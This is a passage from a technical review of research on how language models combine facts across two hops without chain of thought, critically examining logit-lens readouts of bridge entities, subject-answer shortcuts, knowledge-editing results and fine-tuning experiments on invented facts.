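The shared documents in the second row probably favour countries over birth years. A short biography gives the year of birth once or twice, among many other years, such as those of a first film, a marriage or an award. It may name the person's country many times, and every nationality and city it mentions is a further clue to the country. A name alone may therefore be enough to pick out one country but is unlikely to pick out one year.

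This difference could explain the gap in latent composability as well as the gap in readouts. Suppose a scientist's name brings up her country in the early layers, before the model has used the words "was born in". The later layers can then retrieve that country's capital or currency. The model reaches the correct answer through the bridge entity, without a subject-answer shortcut, but the first relation has contributed almost nothing. When the bridge entity is a year, the model has to use the relation to choose among several candidates. In the single-fact prompts that Yu and colleagues studied in LLaMA 2 7B, the relation began to favour the requested name only at about layer 19 or 20 of 32. If something similar happens here, the right year may emerge too late for the second lookup. Biran and colleagues suspected this failure in the wrong answers they studied.

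This is speculation, but it shows that high scores on shortcut-free questions don't count against association, which may even help raise those scores.

Chance could also contribute to the difference in readouts. There are only about 200 countries, and a few of them account for a large share of all mentions, so a country named at random will quite often be the right one. Li and colleagues found the same problem with favourite sports and board games. Years of birth are spread much more evenly, and all four digits have to match. Counting how often the generated texts contain a wrong country or year would show how large this effect is.

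People who moved between countries offer a better test of association. Albert Einstein was born in Germany and died in the United States, and documents about him often mention both countries, so each is a good matched distractor for the other. If the readout favours Germany after "the country where Albert Einstein was born" and the United States after "the country where Albert Einstein died", the name alone can't explain the difference. Repeating this with people who moved in the opposite direction would control for any general link between "born" and Germany. If latent composability for such people fell towards the level for questions whose bridge entity is a year, that would suggest the high scores for countries depend on subjects with a single obvious country.

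The reverse test could use events strongly associated with a single year. For example, 1066 appears far more often than any other year in documents about the Battle of Hastings. If models could combine such facts nearly as well as facts about countries, the difficulty with birth years would lie in choosing the right year. If they still failed, the difficulty would lie with years themselves, perhaps because a model seldom has to look up anything by year.

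The second possibility has some support. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that models learned to combine facts only about individuals who had appeared in text that combined facts. Ordinary text probably combines facts in this way much more often for countries than for years, as when an article on an author mentions the capital of her country. The SOCRATES filter removes documents that link the subject with the answer to a particular question, but it can leave those that link the subject with other facts about its country.

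### Old answers that survive an edit

SOCRATES excludes subject-answer pairs that share documents. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, kept them and looked for signs of shortcuts in GPT-J and LLaMA 2 7B. They used 3,000 two-, three- and four-hop questions from MQuAKE. For more than two thirds of these, the subject and final answer appeared together in Wikipedia. One question asks for the nationality of Twitter's chief executive. "Twitter" appears with "United States of America" 35,435 times in Wikipedia, so a model could easily answer correctly without knowing who runs the company.

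Some of the counts may be too high. The paper reports 25,834 joint appearances of Fanta and Atlanta, where the soft drink's manufacturer has its headquarters. That number is hard to believe, and it may include matches to words such as "Fantasy" and "Fantastic".

Ju and colleagues first measured shortcuts with knowledge neurons, the MLP neurons that contribute most to the probability of the correct answer. They reasoned that a model that works through each hop should reuse many of the neurons it needs for the separate facts. In GPT-J, the overlap was 2.89% for questions whose subject and answer appear together more than ten times, and 3.41% for the rest. With chain of thought, the figures were 3.46% and 3.61%. Both differences are in the direction the shortcut account predicts, but they are small, and the overlap is low in both groups.

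According to the abstract, shortcut strength is highly correlated with co-occurrence. The paper's correlation of 0.74, however, is between co-occurrence counts in Wikipedia and those in Dolma, a public collection of training text. It shows that Wikipedia is a fair substitute for a larger collection, but it doesn't show that co-occurrence produces shortcuts.

The editing experiment by Ju and colleagues is more informative. In their example, a model gives Japan as the host of the next Olympic Games, and therefore Asia as the host continent. After an edit changes the host country to France, a model that derives the continent from the country should answer "Europe", while one that learned a direct link between the Games and Asia will still answer "Asia". They edited one or more facts behind each question with three standard methods (MEND, ROME and MEMIT) and then asked three versions of the question.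 They counted a shortcut failure if the model answered all the single-fact questions correctly after the edit but still gave the old answer to the multi-hop question.

The table shows how often this happened for at least one of the three versions, and how often at least one version received the correct new answer. Each cell gives the figure for all questions, then the figure for questions whose subject and answer appear together more than ten times.

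| Model and editing method | Old answer | Correct new answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 19.0% / 25.8% | 23.0% / 29.2% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 14.6% / 18.8% | 8.9% / 13.7% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 19.2% / 25.9% | 9.0% / 12.5% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, MEND | 21.0% / 31.1% | 20.0% / 25.0% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, ROME | 24.1% / 32.1% | 12.2% / 17.7% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, MEMIT | 21.6% / 29.3% | 12.6% / 17.5% |

The model gave the old answer more often when the subject and answer often appear together, as the shortcut account predicts. Questions on which it kept the old answer in all three versions also had especially high co-occurrence counts. But the model also gave the correct new answer more often for frequent pairs, and a stronger shortcut should make that rarer. Questions with frequent pairs may simply concern more familiar subjects, for which the model is more likely to give some relevant answer, old or new.

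Giving the old answer after an edit also doesn't prove that the model skipped the bridge entity. An edit can change the reply to a direct question without changing what the model recalls while answering a longer one. If "the next Olympic Games" still brings up Japan inside the model, it can reach "Asia" in two steps. The rank-one editing study in the previous section makes this plausible, because an edit in an early layer works poorly for a fact that the model looks up in a late one. A bridge readout after the edit would help separate the two explanations. If France were readable and the model still answered "Asia", a shortcut would be more likely. If Japan were still readable, the edit would probably have failed to reach the first hop.

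Ju and colleagues also tried to erase the shortcuts by setting the important neurons for the multi-hop question to zero. In LLaMA 2 7B, old answers on the questions with frequent pairs fell from 29–32% to 21–25%. In GPT-J, they fell by 0.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The share of correct new answers changed much less, with results ranging from a 1.2-point loss to a 2.7-point gain. Ju and colleagues chose these neurons for their contribution to the original answer, so zeroing them should make that answer rarer whether or not the model uses a shortcut to reach it.

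### Newer models without chain of thought

The low scores for years do not hold for the strongest recent models. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + (atomic number of Technetium))?" The models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-hop questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4 answered 17%. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives a model more tokens to compute over but no useful text, raised the scores to 60% and 31%. GPT-4 scored 9.7% in its best setting.

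These are plain accuracies, so they are not directly comparable with latent composability. The difference hardly matters for Opus 4.5, the newest Claude model in the study, because it answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated Gemini's result at a little under 10%.

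Another of his tests suggests that much of the difficulty comes from having to recall the facts in order. When he asked for the sum of two separate facts, such as an atomic number and the age at which someone died, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time after seeing the question five times. On the two-hop questions, Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. A sum also takes two facts, but the model can recall both at once because neither depends on the other.

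Greenblatt limits shortcuts through the design of the questions. An element's atomic number has no natural connection with a prize year, and he chose templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time. He does not describe a search for training documents that contain both the subject and the answer. Even in arbitrary questions, the two can appear together by accident. The laureate in the technetium example pioneered the use of radioactive tracers, and technetium is now one of the most widely used tracers in medicine, so histories of the field could well mention both.

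He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which precedes "Andrew Johnson" so often that it almost amounts to the name. This removes the most obvious subject-bridge associations. But technetium appears with the number 43 in every periodic table, and any test that uses known facts will have pairs like this.

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts he wrote himself (*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*). OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any response. In one group of prompts, the model has to recall which inventor gave his name to Belgrade's airport, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each longer version of the prompt replaces one name with a description.

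| The question starts from | Astra correct | Sol correct | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube, and its farthest-downstream capital | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm, and the longest river through it | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birth city, and the longest river through it | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain grows, which would be odd if the model had memorised the answer. The step from the Danube to Ulm makes no clear difference, since 70% and 62% are within sampling error. Ulm is so closely associated with the Danube that the model may hardly need the words "longest river". With only one question per row, this is only suggestive.

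Subramani calls the study unsystematic, and his only control for memorisation is that he made up the questions. This is a reasonable safeguard against the models having memorised the answer to a whole question. A direct link from Belgrade is also unlikely to favour the right element, because Belgrade is no more closely related to that element than to dozens of others. Neither point rules out associations between neighbouring links in the chain. Both he and Greenblatt worked from the models' written answers, so their results can't show whether a bridge entity was readable at any point.

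Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from a looped design, in which the hidden states pass through the same layers more than once. That would give the model a second chance to look up a fact in its early layers, much as back-patching does. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that such a loop let a small model answer two-hop questions that it otherwise always got wrong.

Other recent figures come from tasks that may not require recall. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports 100% for Astra and 63% for GPT-5.5 on an "n-hop lookup" benchmark with up to ten hops, but following links in a lookup task is different from retrieving facts learned in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the facts in the prompt and asked a two-hop question about three people's birth years. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right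 about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of background text were added. A model of roughly Mistral 7B's size can therefore fail to combine facts even when it doesn't need to recall them.

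## Readouts on shortcut questions and on shortcut-free questions compared

SOCRATES leaves out questions with known shortcuts, so it can't show whether the bridge entity is harder to read when a model takes one. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, compared the two kinds of question with the logit lens. In shortcut-free questions, words connected with the bridge entity made up more than half of the readout at the subject token. In shortcut questions, they were almost absent. (The lead author here is Yiran Yang. Sohee Yang led the "Superstition" and SOCRATES papers.)

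The difference between the two groups seems to count against the association account. If a name makes associated names readable regardless of the question, "France" should be readable from "Eiffel Tower" in both groups. But only the shortcut-free questions were screened for whether the model knows the bridge entity, which may explain much of the difference.

### Sorting the questions

Yiran Yang and colleagues took questions from the 2WikiMultiHop dataset and from a collection written by people, and put them into a common form, such as "The country of citizenship of the director of Lilli's Marriage is". The number of questions differs between the eight models they tested, from 4,728 for LLaMA 2 7B to 5,530 for LLaMA 2 13B, for example, apparently because they kept only those that the model answers correctly.

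They then altered each question in three ways to detect shortcuts:

| Result of the change | Shortcut it suggests | Questions, 7B | Questions, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms make the model change its answer | Memorised wording | 132 | 148 |
| The answer stays correct with the subject hidden | Relation-answer shortcut | 728 | 996 |
| The answer stays correct with a relation hidden | Subject-answer shortcut | 1,018 | 1,102 |

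These form the shortcut group, which has 1,878 questions for the 7B model and 2,246 for the 13B model. Only about half of them show signs of a direct link between subject and answer.

A question had to show none of these shortcuts and have a single correct answer to enter the latent-reasoning group. The model also had to answer the single-fact questions correctly and name the right bridge entity when it wrote out its reasoning. Only 328 questions met these conditions for the 7B model and 543 for the 13B model. About half of each model's questions belong to neither group.

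The paper's examples don't always follow its rules. The question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located illustrates a shortcut in the opening figure and latent reasoning in an appendix. According to the appendix, the subject and answer in such questions rarely appear together, but the Eiffel Tower and Paris often do. Another example, the year of the Olympic Games in the tower's city, has more than one correct answer because Paris has hosted the Summer Games three times.

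### Bridge words at the subject token

In both groups, blocking the final token's attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by 40% to 50% at its worst. Yiran Yang and colleagues therefore concentrated on the subject's last token. They took the 1,000 tokens that the logit lens scored highest there and calculated the attribute rate, the share that appears in Wikipedia paragraphs about a given entity. Geva and colleagues had used the top 50 tokens and measured the rate only for the subject. Here there are separate rates for the subject, the bridge entity and the answer:

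| Words connected with | 7B, shortcut | 7B, latent reasoning | 13B, shortcut | 13B, latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 48% | 53% | 52% | 54% |
| Bridge entity | 5% | 58% | 8% | 61% |
| Answer | 35% | 38% | 38% | 40% |

The groups differ sharply only for the bridge entity. The 58% means that about 580 of the 1,000 tokens appear in text about the bridge entity, not that its name was readable in 58% of the questions. Yiran Yang and colleagues tracked the name's rank across the layers. In latent-reasoning questions, the name ranked near the top of the vocabulary in the middle layers, then fell in the upper ones. The answer's average rank levelled off at around 980, much as Geva and colleagues found for single facts.

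Zeroing the attention updates in the middle layers also markedly changed the bridge entity's rate. This would fit a model that uses the earlier words of the question to select the bridge entity, though attention also joins the tokens of a name.

The 5% on shortcut questions is surprisingly low. A set of 1,100 words, roughly the average size in the study by Geva and colleagues, would cover about 3% of LLaMA 2's 32,000-token vocabulary, so random tokens would score almost as well. Text about related entities shares many ordinary words, so a token can count for more than one entity. On the 7B model's latent-reasoning questions, the rates for subject and bridge entity add up to 111%, so at least 11% of the tokens must count for both. It is odd, then, that the tokens read out on shortcut questions fit the subject and the answer so well but hardly ever fit the bridge entity.

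The published examples don't resolve this. The list for "Machu Picchu" begins with "Peru", the bridge entity in a question about the country's language. The list for "Eiffel Tower" omits "France" but includes "Seine" and "Lyon", which any reasonable collection of paragraphs about France would contain.

### The attribute rate ratio

To classify individual questions, Yiran Yang and colleagues defined the attribute rate ratio:

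ARR(b, o) = log(AR(b) / AR(o))

Here AR(b) is the attribute rate of the bridge entity and AR(o) is that of the answer. They calculate the ratio over a few consecutive layers, five in the 7B model, around the point where the curves change direction. A value above 0 counts as latent reasoning, and a value of 0 or less as a shortcut. With the natural logarithm, the 7B model's group averages give log(58/38) = 0.42 for latent reasoning and log(5/35) = −1.95 for shortcuts.

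Across the eight models, the ratio correctly classified 89% to 92% of the shortcut questions and 86% to 89% of the latent-reasoning questions. But a "latent reasoning" label is less reliable than those percentages, because shortcut questions are much more common. In the 7B model, about 288 of the 328 latent-reasoning questions and about 182 of the 1,878 shortcut questions would get this label, so it would be right only 61% of the time. Labeling every question a shortcut would be correct 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the ratio.

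The ratio also came from the difference between these two groups, and the paper reports no separate test set. The ratio's accuracy shows how well the readout reproduces the original sorting. If the sorting separates facts the model knows from facts it doesn't, the ratio will too.

An appendix applies the measure to a three-hop question about the capital of the country where the discoverer of radium was born. The values are differences between two logits, not logarithms of attribute rates, so the example doesn't test the ratio as defined.

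### Does the contrast count against association?

The association account predicts a readable bridge entity only if the model has learned to connect that entity with the subject. A model may answer a shortcut question without having learned this connection, for instance by guessing that a film's director is American because most directors in its training data are. Yiran Yang and colleagues don't describe checking for the connection in the shortcut group.

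This effect could be large, because only 328 (12%) of the 2,850 questions that showed no shortcut in the 7B model passed the later checks and entered the latent-reasoning group. If the shortcut questions had passed at the same rate, and bridge words appeared at a rate of 58% for those that passed and 4% for the others, the average would be about 10%. That would account for most of the drop from 58% to the observed 5%. (The 4% is the rate that the paper reports for shortcut questions after it replaces the subject.) This is only an illustration, since some questions may have failed for other reasons, such as having several valid answers.

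Liu and colleagues required the model to know each individual fact but did not remove shortcuts. At the subject token, they could often decode all the entities in a question, and the first bridge entity frequently had the highest decoding rate. We would expect this if knowledge of the first fact matters more than the absence of a shortcut. However, their method, Patchscopes, can add the bridge entity from the model's own knowledge after the patch.

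If a model still answers "Paris" when the relation "the country where" is hidden, it may have gone straight from the Eiffel Tower to the city. But the tower's name may also have brought up France, whose capital the model then retrieved. The sorting would count both cases as shortcuts, though on the association account the bridge entity should be especially readable in the second.

The paper gives no separate attribute rate for this subgroup, but the group average limits it. Even if the bridge entity's rate were zero in all the other shortcut questions, it could average no more than 9% in these 1,018 (5% × 1,878 / 1,018). So if the measurements are sound, strong subject-answer links usually don't come with a readable bridge entity. This rules out a crude version of the association account, in which every well-known connection of a famous name appears in the readout. Association could still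 explain the readouts for facts the model knows, because a model can link a film with the Netherlands without having learned the director's name.

The low rate on shortcut questions is equally hard to explain under the resolution account. These questions also contain the subject and the first relation, so a model that knows the first fact and resolves descriptions as it reads them should make the bridge entity readable, even if a shortcut then supplies the answer. To keep either account, we have to assume that the model doesn't know the first fact, that it suppresses the bridge entity, or that the measure fails to detect it.

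Differences in entity type could account for at most 11 of the 53 percentage points. Countries are the bridge entity in 24.5% of the shortcut questions and 29.3% of the latent-reasoning questions, and years in 10.0% and 15.9%. Changing the type of about 11% of the questions would make the two distributions equal. The groups may also differ in their relations and in how famous their subjects are. An appendix discusses the answer's popularity as a possible bias and suggests comparing equally popular entities, but it includes no results from such a comparison and no proposed control for the subject's fame.

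Some names also give the bridge entity away, as in the example question about the Sydney Opera House. In building SOCRATES, Sohee Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess, from the name alone, the country where a person was born or a university is located. They removed the question if either model guessed correctly, as with the University of Washington, and kept cases such as Natalie Portman and Israel. This probably also removed some strong learned associations, because a model can't easily guess from a name without using what it has learned about it. SOCRATES's country questions are therefore somewhat better protected against association than its document filter alone would suggest. Yiran Yang and colleagues describe no similar step.

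Word order raises a further problem. In "the country where Nelson Mandela was born", "was born" comes after the subject. At "Mandela", the model has processed the word "country" but nothing that indicates whether the question concerns his birth, his death or his exile. In the paper's main list of examples, all seven questions with a city or country as the bridge entity have this form. An appendix adds one that doesn't, about the capital of "the country with the Pyramids of Giza". If most of the dataset resembles the main list, the problem affects up to 42% of the latent-reasoning questions. For those questions, the expected type of answer and the name's own associations could produce the whole readout.

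### Replacing the subject and retraining the model

Yiran Yang and colleagues validated the ratio by changing the subject and by fine-tuning the model to favour shortcuts. The table shows the attribute rates in latent-reasoning questions, first for the 7B model and then for the 13B model.

| Words connected with | Original | New subject | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original subject | 53% / 54% | 28% / 35% | 57% / 52% |
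| Original bridge entity | 58% / 61% | 15% / 18% | 27% / 24% |
| Original answer | 38% / 40% | 25% / 16% | 37% / 36% |

For the first check, they changed the subject, for example from the Eiffel Tower to Big Ben, and words about France became much rarer. This shows that the readout responds to the subject, but all the accounts predict this result, as they do for Yang and colleagues' subject swap, because Big Ben is not in France and also has weaker ties to France than the Eiffel Tower does.

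Replacing the subject with an unrelated one provides a useful baseline. Bridge words still make up 15% of the readout in the 7B model's latent-reasoning questions, but only 4% in its shortcut questions. Some of the original contrast must therefore come from the bridge entities or their sets of Wikipedia words, perhaps because one group has longer or more general paragraphs. Subtracting these baselines still leaves a large contrast, with 43 percentage points for the latent-reasoning questions and 1 for the shortcut questions.

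In the fine-tuning check, the added training text repeats a question and then gives its answer, as in the Eiffel Tower question followed by "Paris is the capital city". After this training, the bridge entity's rate in latent-reasoning questions fell by more than half, while the rates for the subject and the answer changed by at most four percentage points. General damage to the model would probably have lowered all three rates.

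Fine-tuning didn't remove any earlier text that mentions the subject with the bridge entity, so past co-occurrence can't permanently determine how readable a bridge entity is. The drop in readability is consistent with the model resolving the description less often because it has a quicker route to the answer. But fine-tuning could also have weakened the association between the subject and the bridge entity. Reading out the bare name before and after fine-tuning would help to separate these possibilities, since that readout doesn't involve resolving a description. Fine-tuning on the same amount of text about the subject that doesn't mention the answer would show how much of the drop is due to the new shortcut.

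In the appendix, individual values of the ratio fall from 0.75 to 0.42 after a subject replacement and from 0.65 to 0.20 after fine-tuning. Both final values are above zero, so the stated rule would still classify these cases as latent reasoning. But the averages in the table give negative ratios for both models after fine-tuning and for the 7B model after the subject replacement.

### Suppressing words about the bridge entity

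A readable bridge entity might have no influence on the answer. To test this, Yiran Yang and colleagues lowered the scores of words about the bridge entity that were not also in the subject's set, and slightly raised the scores of words about the subject. They then converted the changed scores back into a hidden state:

h′ = z′ · W_U†

The vector z′ contains the changed logits, and W_U†, the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix, maps z′ to the hidden state whose logits come closest to it. Applying this change over seven consecutive layers in the 7B model and ten in the 13B model made the answer less likely in both, though less so in the 13B model. The researchers conclude that information about the bridge entity is decisive for the answer.

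The intervention may be too broad to support this. In the 7B model, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has to reproduce 32,000 logits, so lowering the logits of a chosen set of words also changes many others. The answer is a fact about the bridge entity, so it will often be among the words to suppress. In the paper's question about the birthplace of the director of the film *Late Night*, text about the director is likely to mention the birthplace, while text about the film may not. The method would then lower the answer's score directly.

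An appendix reports that adjusting the weight of the answer words made no significant difference, but it gives no figures. The paper gives suppression results only for latent-reasoning questions. Suppressing an equal number of unrelated words, or repeating the test on shortcut questions, would show whether the effect is specific to the bridge entity.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* gives another reason for caution about words read out with the output matrix. It tested 213 questions in which a newly learned fact supplies the bridge entity. Qwen2.5 7B answered 30% correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, and 29% when a training term was added to make the new entity's name readable with the logit lens. Accuracy rose to 71% when training matched the hidden state to the one the model forms when it reads the entity's name in ordinary text. Making a name readable therefore does not by itself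 make the entity usable in the second hop, and a usable representation may not produce a long list of related words.

Yiran Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is indirect and that they have not rigorously verified the ratio. They also note that the latent-reasoning group is small, that they mainly studied two-hop questions, and that the steps a model writes out may differ from its internal process. The last point affects the sorting, because they used the written steps to decide which questions involve latent reasoning.

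### Sensitivity to a false first fact

Yiran Yang and colleagues also tested the ratio on questions outside the two groups. They took two-hop questions that a model had answered correctly from another dataset, MuSiQue, and added a false statement about the first fact. Depending on the model, the ratio was positive for 15% to 25% of the questions where the model kept its correct answer and for 46% to 59% of those where it changed its answer.

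This pattern is expected if a positive ratio marks questions whose answers depend on the bridge entity. But one passage in the paper swaps the descriptions of these two sets of questions, contradicting the paper's own formulas and examples. If that passage were correct, the result would suggest the opposite. Even a confirmed result would not show whether the model had found the bridge entity by resolution or by association, because a false statement could override the entity in either case.

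### Shortcuts that form without co-occurrence

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison directly or published a critique of it. The closest parallel comes from *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, in which a small transformer learned made-up facts and some of their two-hop combinations. After 3,000 training steps, it had memorised two-hop answers, and the logit lens showed the answer before any clear bridge entity. By 100,000 steps, it could answer new combinations, and the bridge entity had become readable at the first relation, as in the fully trained model.

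This supports the link between memorised answers and a missing bridge entity. Each entity had 20 randomly chosen facts, so its name alone could hardly identify the right bridge entity. The later readout in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* must therefore depend on the relation. Names in ordinary text have much more uneven associations, so the result may not apply to the subject token of, for example, a question about the Eiffel Tower.

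Other work questions whether the two groups can be kept apart at all. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, studied a model so simple that it just adds up a contribution from each word of the question:

score(answer) = W(subject, answer) + W(r1, answer) + W(r2, answer)

A model was trained on single facts and on examples in which a bridge entity is repeated. The subject and the answer never appeared together in training, but the model learned a positive link between them and could answer two-hop questions. There is also a proof that this happens in the simplest dataset studied when the number of entities is large. A direct subject-answer link can thus develop from separately learned facts, without co-occurrence.

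Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained language models on single facts from TwoHopFact, the dataset behind the "Superstition" experiment. They tested the models with incomplete prompts such as "the novel was born in the city of", which leaves out the author. When a model had learned to answer the full two-hop question, the correct city also became much more likely after the incomplete prompt. The increase was slight for questions the model still got wrong.

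Yiran Yang and colleagues use nearly the same test to detect subject-answer shortcuts, so their shortcut group could include questions the model answers by combining two facts it has learned well. Lin and colleagues interpret the increase as a direct link from novel to city, but the model might also supply the missing author and then recall the birthplace. The output alone doesn't show which happened. If a bridge readout from the incomplete prompt recovered the author, that would suggest that the supposed shortcut still passes through the bridge entity.

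## Invented facts whose co-occurrence the experimenter controls

For most pretrained models, only the company that trained them can check how often "Eiffel Tower" and "France" appeared in the same document. With public data such as OLMo's, researchers can count the documents, but they still have to work with the facts already in the data. If an experimenter instead invents a character called Russ who is married to Hay, a model can learn about the couple only from text the experimenter wrote, so the experimenter decides which names ever appear together.

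Some researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on invented facts, and others train small models from scratch on invented facts alone. Their results confirm that putting the subject and answer in one document can be enough to raise two-hop accuracy. In the small models, a bridge entity could be readable long before the model was able to use it. One model could name a bridge entity although its training data never stated the link between that entity and the subject.

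### Two facts in separate documents

*Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, revised in November 2025, uses 693 invented triplets such as (Russ, Hay, Showing), in which Russ's spouse is Hay and Hay was born in the city of Showing. For 450 triplets, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without chain of thought, to teach the model to combine facts. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, and the two-hop questions were used to test the model. With 30 paraphrases of each question, the training data had 68,580 examples.

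Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and could combine them in a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy stayed at chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also measured the loss on an answer, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. The loss was almost the same for the correct city as for a city taken from another question, so the models had not learned even a weak preference for the correct answer.

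In this setting, Russ and Hay share documents, and so do Hay and Showing, but Russ and Showing never do. If associations chained together, from Russ to Hay to Showing, the correct city should have become at least slightly more likely, but it didn't. Two well-learned associations evidently don't produce a two-hop answer on their own.

A follow-up experiment comes close to testing the association account of readouts. The researchers added a training term that rewarded Llama for making the bridge entity readable with the logit lens at layer 10 of 32, at the end of the description:

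total loss = language-modelling loss + c × (−log p(bridge entity))

Here p is the logit-lens probability, and c sets the weight of the added term. The added term fell to zero on the training questions, so the bridge entity became almost perfectly readable. The term stayed close to its chance level on the test questions, although the training data stated the first fact of each of those questions in 30 different ways.

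Appearing repeatedly with Russ was therefore not enough to make "Hay" readable at that point. This result counts against the simplest form of the association account, but it covers only one layer and one token, and the name may have been readable later. The result also shows that a model can memorise which name to make readable for each question without learning a first hop that works for new questions.

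Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the model failed because it stored the facts in the wrong order. They trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, and the model still failed. They had reason to doubt this explanation from the start, because if storage order were the only obstacle and facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance.

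### The same facts in one document

In the next experiment, the researchers put both facts of a triplet in the same training document, always in logical order. Llama's two-hop accuracy without chain of thought rose above zero. The facts, the model and the test questions were the same as before, so the improvement must have come from how the facts were grouped.

This result is more direct evidence for subject-answer shortcuts than counts from natural text, which can't separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of fame. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a shared document makes "Russ" directly predictive of "Showing", which separate documents cannot do. Their result supports excluding questions whose subject and answer share a document, as the SOCRATES dataset does. It concerns only answers, so it doesn't show whether sharing a document also makes the bridge entity easier to read.

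When the researchers placed unrelated material between the two facts, accuracy could drop, but the loss remained better than chance. In an online discussion of *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, a reader pointed out that a model might have learned only which names and cities share a document, which would let it beat chance by naming any city from the right document. One author agreed that success in the same-document setting probably doesn't count as true reasoning, and wished they had compared the results with this kind of guessing.

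The reader then repeated the version with three unrelated triplets in each document. One run reached about 25% accuracy, compared with roughly 5% in the paper, and the reader took this as a sign of real two-hop reasoning. But each document contains four triplets and therefore four cities, so a model that remembered the document and picked a city at random would also be right 25% of the time. The reader later suggested counting how often the model names one of the three wrong cities, which would distinguish two-hop reasoning from this kind of guessing.

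Llama also scored above zero without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts, mixed with the facts of ten other triplets. In that case, the model doesn't have to recall anything, because attention can find both facts in the prompt.

### One invented fact and one natural fact

The models did better when only the first fact was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that, for example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. They built 17 such datasets, each with around 20 invented facts, and trained separate models on each. The models recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. They answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without chain of thought. If all the correct answers came from questions whose second fact the models knew, they combined about 31%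 of the pairs of facts they knew (20/65).

This result changed the paper's conclusion. The first version, *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), stated in its subtitle that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The revised version calls the 20% result definitive evidence that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning, because no shortcut could lift the models above chance.

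This is convincing for programming languages. No document links the invented Nadia to the creator of Scala, so the model must have used the language to connect them. In the country examples, however, the names may hint at the country. In one example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is born in Finland, and Virtanen is among the most common Finnish surnames.

However, the experiment doesn't separate resolution from association. Each model learned only one kind of fact about its invented people, so Scala is the only thing it learned to associate with Nadia. The model could still answer in two steps without using the words "favourite programming language", by recalling Scala from Nadia's name alone and then looking up its creator. Training the model on equal numbers of sentences saying that Nadia loves Scala and that she hates Perl would provide a matched distractor and force the model to use the relation.

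### Does stating a fact teach only co-occurrence?

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argue that ordinary sentences mostly teach a model which words go together. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital that is famous for an animal. The capital of Andoria, for example, is Copperton, which is famous for its lion. They then wrote the facts in two ways.

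The "narrative" text states each fact directly in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The "referencing" text refers to the city only indirectly. It might say that Copperton is green and three other cities are red, blue and yellow, then that the capital of Andoria is green. Other versions are multiple-choice questions. The table shows accuracy with five solved examples in the prompt.

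| Model | Single facts, narrative | Single facts, referencing | Two-hop, narrative | Two-hop, referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 38.8% | 92.5% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 100% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 95.0% | 36.2% | 81.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the narrative text taught co-occurrence and the referencing text taught the facts themselves. As evidence, they compared the probability of the city after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after the same words with "is not". After narrative training, the two were nearly equal. But a model could ignore "not" and still use the relation. Asking for Andoria's largest city would be a better test here, though each country in the dataset has only one city, so the models had little reason to learn the difference between "capital" and "largest".

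The labels are also misleading. The narrative text states the relation every time, so it is more than bare co-occurrence. The referencing text still contains co-occurrence as Zhang and colleagues define it, which requires the correct entity to appear with the subject more often than any other entity does. The correct capital appears in every passage about its country, while each of the other 19 cities has only a 3 in 19 (16%) chance of appearing in a given passage.

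A more important difference is what the model has to predict. In narrative text, it can often learn to write "Copperton" after "Andoria". In the example with colours, it has to write "green", which is already a small two-hop task because it must identify the capital and then use it to find the colour. The experiment therefore shows that training on the same pair of names together can produce knowledge that a model combines easily or knowledge that it mostly can't combine, and a count of shared documents won't distinguish the two.

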